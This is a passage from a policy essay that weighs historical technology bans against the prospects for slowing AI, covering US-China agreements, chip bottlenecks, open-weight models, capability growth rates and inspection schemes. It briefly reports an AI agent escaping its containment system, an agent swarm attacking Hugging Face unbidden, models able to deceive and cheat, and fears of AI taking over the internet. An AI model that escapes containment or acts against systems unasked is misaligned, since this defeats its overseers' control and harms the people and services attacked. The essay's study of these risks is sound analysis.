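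The essay's examples of failure are Catholic monarchies' attempts to control printing, Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. All three governments went on using the technology. Catholic kings licensed printers and censored books, British factories kept their machines, and the American government wanted a way to read other people's encrypted messages. These examples show how hard it is to control other people's use of a technology, but they provide little evidence about whether a state can give one up.

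The examples are also selective, leaving out long-kept secrets such as Greek fire and silk-making. Catholic censorship did not fail everywhere, since Protestantism made little headway in Spain or Italy. The essay's French example is stronger, because Francis I soon gave up his ban on printing.

The essay and the printing story are also hard to reconcile. If the Ottomans really did hold back a hugely valuable technology for two centuries, a government can restrain such a technology for a very long time. But if such bans soon collapse, nobody needs to fear that regulation will hold back AI in the same way. An opponent of restraint could say that bans do great damage before they eventually fail, but would then have to admit that a delay can last for many generations.

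The essay was written by the people who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all the work in the economy, so they have a commercial interest in its conclusion. It ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and people who believe that full automation is coming anyway have less reason to refuse the job. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

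### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work on behalf of individual people. His *Technocalvinism* compares the essay to the religious doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago accepts that technology shapes society but argues that it still leaves room for choice.

Drago's best historical example comes from the same part of the world as the essay's. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not build carts. Some historians explain this by a lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas' backs even though llamas can pull carts. Mexicans did invent the wheel without help from Eurasia, which fits the essay's argument, but for centuries they did not use it for transport,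 which supports Drago. As with the Middle East's switch from carts to camels, no ruler had to forbid anything, so the example does not show that a ban can work.

Drago also says that the essay's claim is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that a technology's advantage was decisive if people develop it and too small if they don't. This is a fair criticism unless someone measures the advantage beforehand, which is sometimes possible for guns. A ruler in the Japanese civil wars could see what matchlocks did to his neighbours' armies, and the claim would have correctly predicted that he would buy them.

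Drago cites renewable energy as an example of successful steering. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and the subsidies helped make them cheap. This is evidence that people can change the order in which technologies mature. But the subsidies promoted an alternative, while most of the pre-modern rulers in these stories were trying to stop a technology.

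In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts more of the essay's premise but still rejects its conclusion. Keller points out that water can stay frozen in a glacier for more than a million years before it runs downhill. The Amish still live without much modern technology, though Keller notes that in a feudal age stronger neighbours would have conquered a less efficient society. How an outcome comes about also matters, even when the outcome itself is fixed. Canada and India both became independent of Britain, but Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with mass displacement and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

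This reply exposes a gap in the essay, which treats delay as a minor concession. It dismisses the worldwide restraint on human cloning because it has lasted only about one generation. For someone who thinks researchers need time to make AI safe, a delay of one generation would be a great success. Barnett and his co-authors would answer that delay costs lives, because AI could produce new medicines sooner. That is a serious argument about whether delay is desirable, not whether it is possible.

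The essay also assumes that humanity will remain as poorly coordinated as it is now. Coordination can improve, as it did when conquest brought Japan's warring lords under a single government. But without conquest, the medieval Church failed to bind independent kings. Anyone who hopes coordination will improve in time to slow AI therefore needs to explain how and when that would happen.

### What a list of cases can prove

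Perrin's defenders can say that one real renunciation refutes the claim that restraint is impossible, but one case shows almost nothing about how likely restraint is to succeed. We would expect one success from a hundred attempts with a 1 per cent chance each, and also from two attempts with an even chance. Maas's list cannot give us a success rate either, even if all 160 candidates are real, because nobody has counted the attempts that failed.

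A list of failures has the same problem in reverse, and it may also be badly unrepresentative. Maas points out that people remember dangerous new weapons and broken treaties, while a technology that nobody built ends up in a footnote. Suppose that the true success rate is *s*, and that later writers record a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The success rate that a reader sees is then

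*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If half of all attempts at restraint succeed, but writers record only 20 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures, the apparent success rate is about 18 per cent, and restraint looks much harder than it is.

Legends in the pre-modern record have the opposite effect, because they add successes that never happened. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, for example, still lists the Ottoman printing ban as fact. In the example above, 100 attempts would leave a record of 10 successes and 45 failures. Adding ten bans that never happened would raise the apparent success rate from 18 to 31 per cent. Nobody knows how large either error is, so counting famous cases cannot give a useful estimate for AI.

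Some technologies disappeared because they were useless, not because anyone resisted them, so missing cases are not automatically evidence for restraint. But the most complete suppressions would be the hardest to find. The story of the unbreakable glass survives because somebody told it. If an emperor had silenced everyone who knew of an invention, historians would have no record of it.

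## Which conditions for restraint hold for AI

The pre-modern cases show what made restraint easier, though counting them cannot give the odds of slowing AI. Rulers held a technology back more successfully when no rival could exploit the resulting weakness, when they could watch the producers, and when they gained something from the restraint. Secrets lasted longest when few people knew them and outsiders could not work them out. Restraint was also easier when a weapon hardly improved, because a state could fall only so far behind.

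### Washington and Beijing

For two centuries, no foreign power was ready to exploit Tokugawa Japan's ageing guns. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, each have to worry about the other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the main American developers, argues for slowing AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

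When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Donald Trump agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a regular dialogue was to start by November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The American treasury secretary said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)),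 but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements.

None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become. A channel for communicating about incidents could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and it might persuade each side that the other is also having trouble controlling its systems. But it does not make falling behind in AI any less harmful to either country.

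The conditions for restraint are better within each country. American AI companies compete fiercely, but a single government can bind them all, as the shogun could bind the lords. So far Washington has preferred promises. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Unlike the shogun, an American president also has to worry that restraining domestic companies would help a foreign enemy.

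### Chips, gunsmiths and downloads

The shogunate could watch gunmaking because most of the smiths worked in a few places. The supply of AI hardware is even more concentrated. Developers train large models on huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on these chips. A factory that needs ASML's machines would be hard to hide, unlike the gun works that the lord of Sendai could conceal in his domain.

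The United States now uses this bottleneck to ban chip exports to a rival while buying as many chips as it can itself. The same few suppliers could help enforce a limit that both countries accepted, since they know who their customers are.

Their monopoly may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype of such a machine in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips. Skilled people similarly brought gunpowder to Korea.

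Developers are also learning to do more with the chips they have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A limit on chips would therefore slow developers, but by less each year as their methods improved.

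Chips matter most while a developer is training a model. The finished model is a file, and anyone can copy it if the developer publishes its weights. It is then like the silkworm eggs that the monks brought to Justinian, which needed only some care to multiply.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that American firms had widely adopted these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

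The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American telephone networks. A model is harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a mast, because a firm can rename it, adapt it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can also remove its safeguards.

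The chairs are politicians who want Americans to stop using Chinese AI, so they have reason to stress the danger. But their main remedy is for the United States to build its own competitive open models, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them. If the legislation succeeds, more models will be available to download.

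Developers can still choose whether to publish a model, and only a few companies can afford to train the best ones. The chairs mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricts access, future models may be easier to control, but nobody can recall the ones people have already downloaded.

### Secrets that two companies find separately

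Published knowledge cannot be recalled, and China's draft export controls of October 2026 reflect this. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers 23 technologies but exempts anything already public through papers or open-source releases. It would restrict companies from installing certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps.

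The Hongwu emperor similarly offered to mix the Koreans' gunpowder for them without teaching them how. Sharing a product while withholding the method works less well for AI, because a model's answers reveal something about how to build another. The House committees say Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale and reproduce the models' abilities.

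Withholding a model altogether has not gained much time either. In April 2026, the American model Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, its maker judged. Five months later, according to the chairs, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. By contrast, the Song dynasty kept its lead in gunpowder weapons for at least 51 years after it restricted the ingredients.

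On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced discoveries that are harder to guard. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

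Byzantine emperors could choose trustworthy men to make Greek fire, but they could not stop a foreigner from inventing it independently. If Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses separately, a third company with similar models may well find them too. Suppose four other developers each have a one-in-five chance of doing so in any year. Even if no insider talks, the secret has a 41 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 17 per cent chance of lasting two. The one-in-five figure is only illustrative. The real chance could be lower, because Anthropic and OpenAI are more alike than most pairs of developers, or higher, because they have let everyone else know that there is something to find.

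Separate discovery is good evidence for the Mechanize essay's argument that inventions arrive when the means to make them exist, whoever makes them. But secrecy can still give defenders a head start of months, which is useful when there is a repair to make. The companies say that newer American standards are unaffected, and both plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027. If their closest rivals are about six months behind, the companies might just be in time, though many smaller organisations will take longer.

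### Falling behind in months

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes such a person an hour, however quickly the model itself works.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

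| If one developer stops for | Its rivals' time horizon grows |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | About 100 times |

A tenfold longer horizon does not give a tenfold greater advantage in business or war, and the horizon may start to double more slowly. If the leader stopped, its rivals would probably slow down too, since some of them learn from its models. Even so, Japan went more than two centuries without a newer kind of gun and then had fifteen years to change course after Perry arrived. A country that gave up advanced AI on its own might have to reconsider within a year.

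AI helps build its own successors more directly than any pre-modern technology did. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems are doing more of the work of building the next ones. If so, a developer that pauses also loses some of its means of catching up.

But fast progress also means that a short delay can achieve more. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models capable enough to deceive and cheat. A restraint with a 30 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have practically no chance of lasting as long as Japan's, but it would have a 49 per cent chance of lasting two years. To give safety researchers more time, a government would therefore need to achieve much less than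 Perrin thought the shogunate had.

### Who gains from going slower

Pre-modern rulers seldom held a technology back for other people's sake. The shogunate did so to keep lords weak, and Ming officials did so to control the treasury. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, gave a broader reason on 30 November 2026, when they proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the aim is to preserve people's freedom and humanity's control over its future.

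They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they are not proposing to renounce anything, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. When an AI agent broke out of the isolated system meant to contain it, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models that September. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

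The leading companies could also profit from a slower race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), a critic of the industry accepts that nothing about AI is inevitable but objects to letting Amodei set the pace. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slowed down now, Anthropic would still be in first place.

Self-interest can support restraint. London's printers helped to enforce limits on presses, and those limits shielded them from competitors. But insiders may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The elders of Kunitomo, for example, defended the shogunate's old restrictions on gunsmiths to keep work from their neighbours.

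The desire to keep power, which led pre-modern rulers to restrain technology, is strongest today in governments. At present it pushes them towards faster progress in AI, because each expects AI to add to its power. That could change if a government came to see its own AI as a threat to its control at home. Japan's shoguns had a similar concern when they licensed guns to keep order.

### An agreement with inspectors

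If the main obstacle to restraint is that no rival will hold back alone, rivals would have to agree to hold back together. Among the pre-modern cases, only the crossbow canon of 1139 resembles such an agreement, and it had no inspectors.

Inspection changes what a rival can expect to gain by cheating. Suppose that each of two rivals values joint restraint at 3, an open race at 1 and a successful secret breach at 5. Inspectors catch a breach in time with probability *d*, and the race then resumes. A cheat can expect

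5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*,

which is less than 3 once *d* is above one half. Inspectors do not have to be perfect, but they have to be quick. If they take six months to find a breach, the cheat's time horizon may already have tripled.

Amodei's plan starts with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check that a company keeps its safety commitments. Banks in some countries already have supervisors who work alongside their staff. Anthropic has committed to having embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. The next steps are common limits among companies in democracies and then an agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be difficult to verify.

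Secrecy hinders inspection even when a company invites the inspectors in. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying that the information could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on removed evidence. That may satisfy the American public, but a Chinese government deciding whether to slow its own developers would want more.

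Inspectors also need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed *perplexity* as a shared yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

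A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a better model scores lower.

Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second, when the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving problems. A limit on perplexity would be easy to game and would push companies to put more effort into the second stage. The shogunate's rules of 1696 had a similar gap, since they classified guns by barrel width and ignored how they fired.

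Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) warns that companies may relabel their work to escape such a limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work toward the limit by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

The crossbow canon shows why the wording of a limit matters as much as inspection. Kings used crossbows openly, so their neighbours hardly needed inspectors. But the canon exempted just wars, and nearly every king could claim that exemption. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could go beyond each limit by showing that it had adequate safeguards. Nearly every developer will think its own safeguards adequate, so someone else has to decide. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first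 limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

The old cases cannot show whether a clear limit with good inspectors would hold, because no pre-modern rivals tried one. They also involve technologies, such as the crossbow, that did only what their owners made them do. By contrast, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

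In Hoffman's tournament, the winner always wants the prize. The two sides in an AI race would have a reason to hold back that no medieval king had, but only if both believed that the winner might lose control of what it had built. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).
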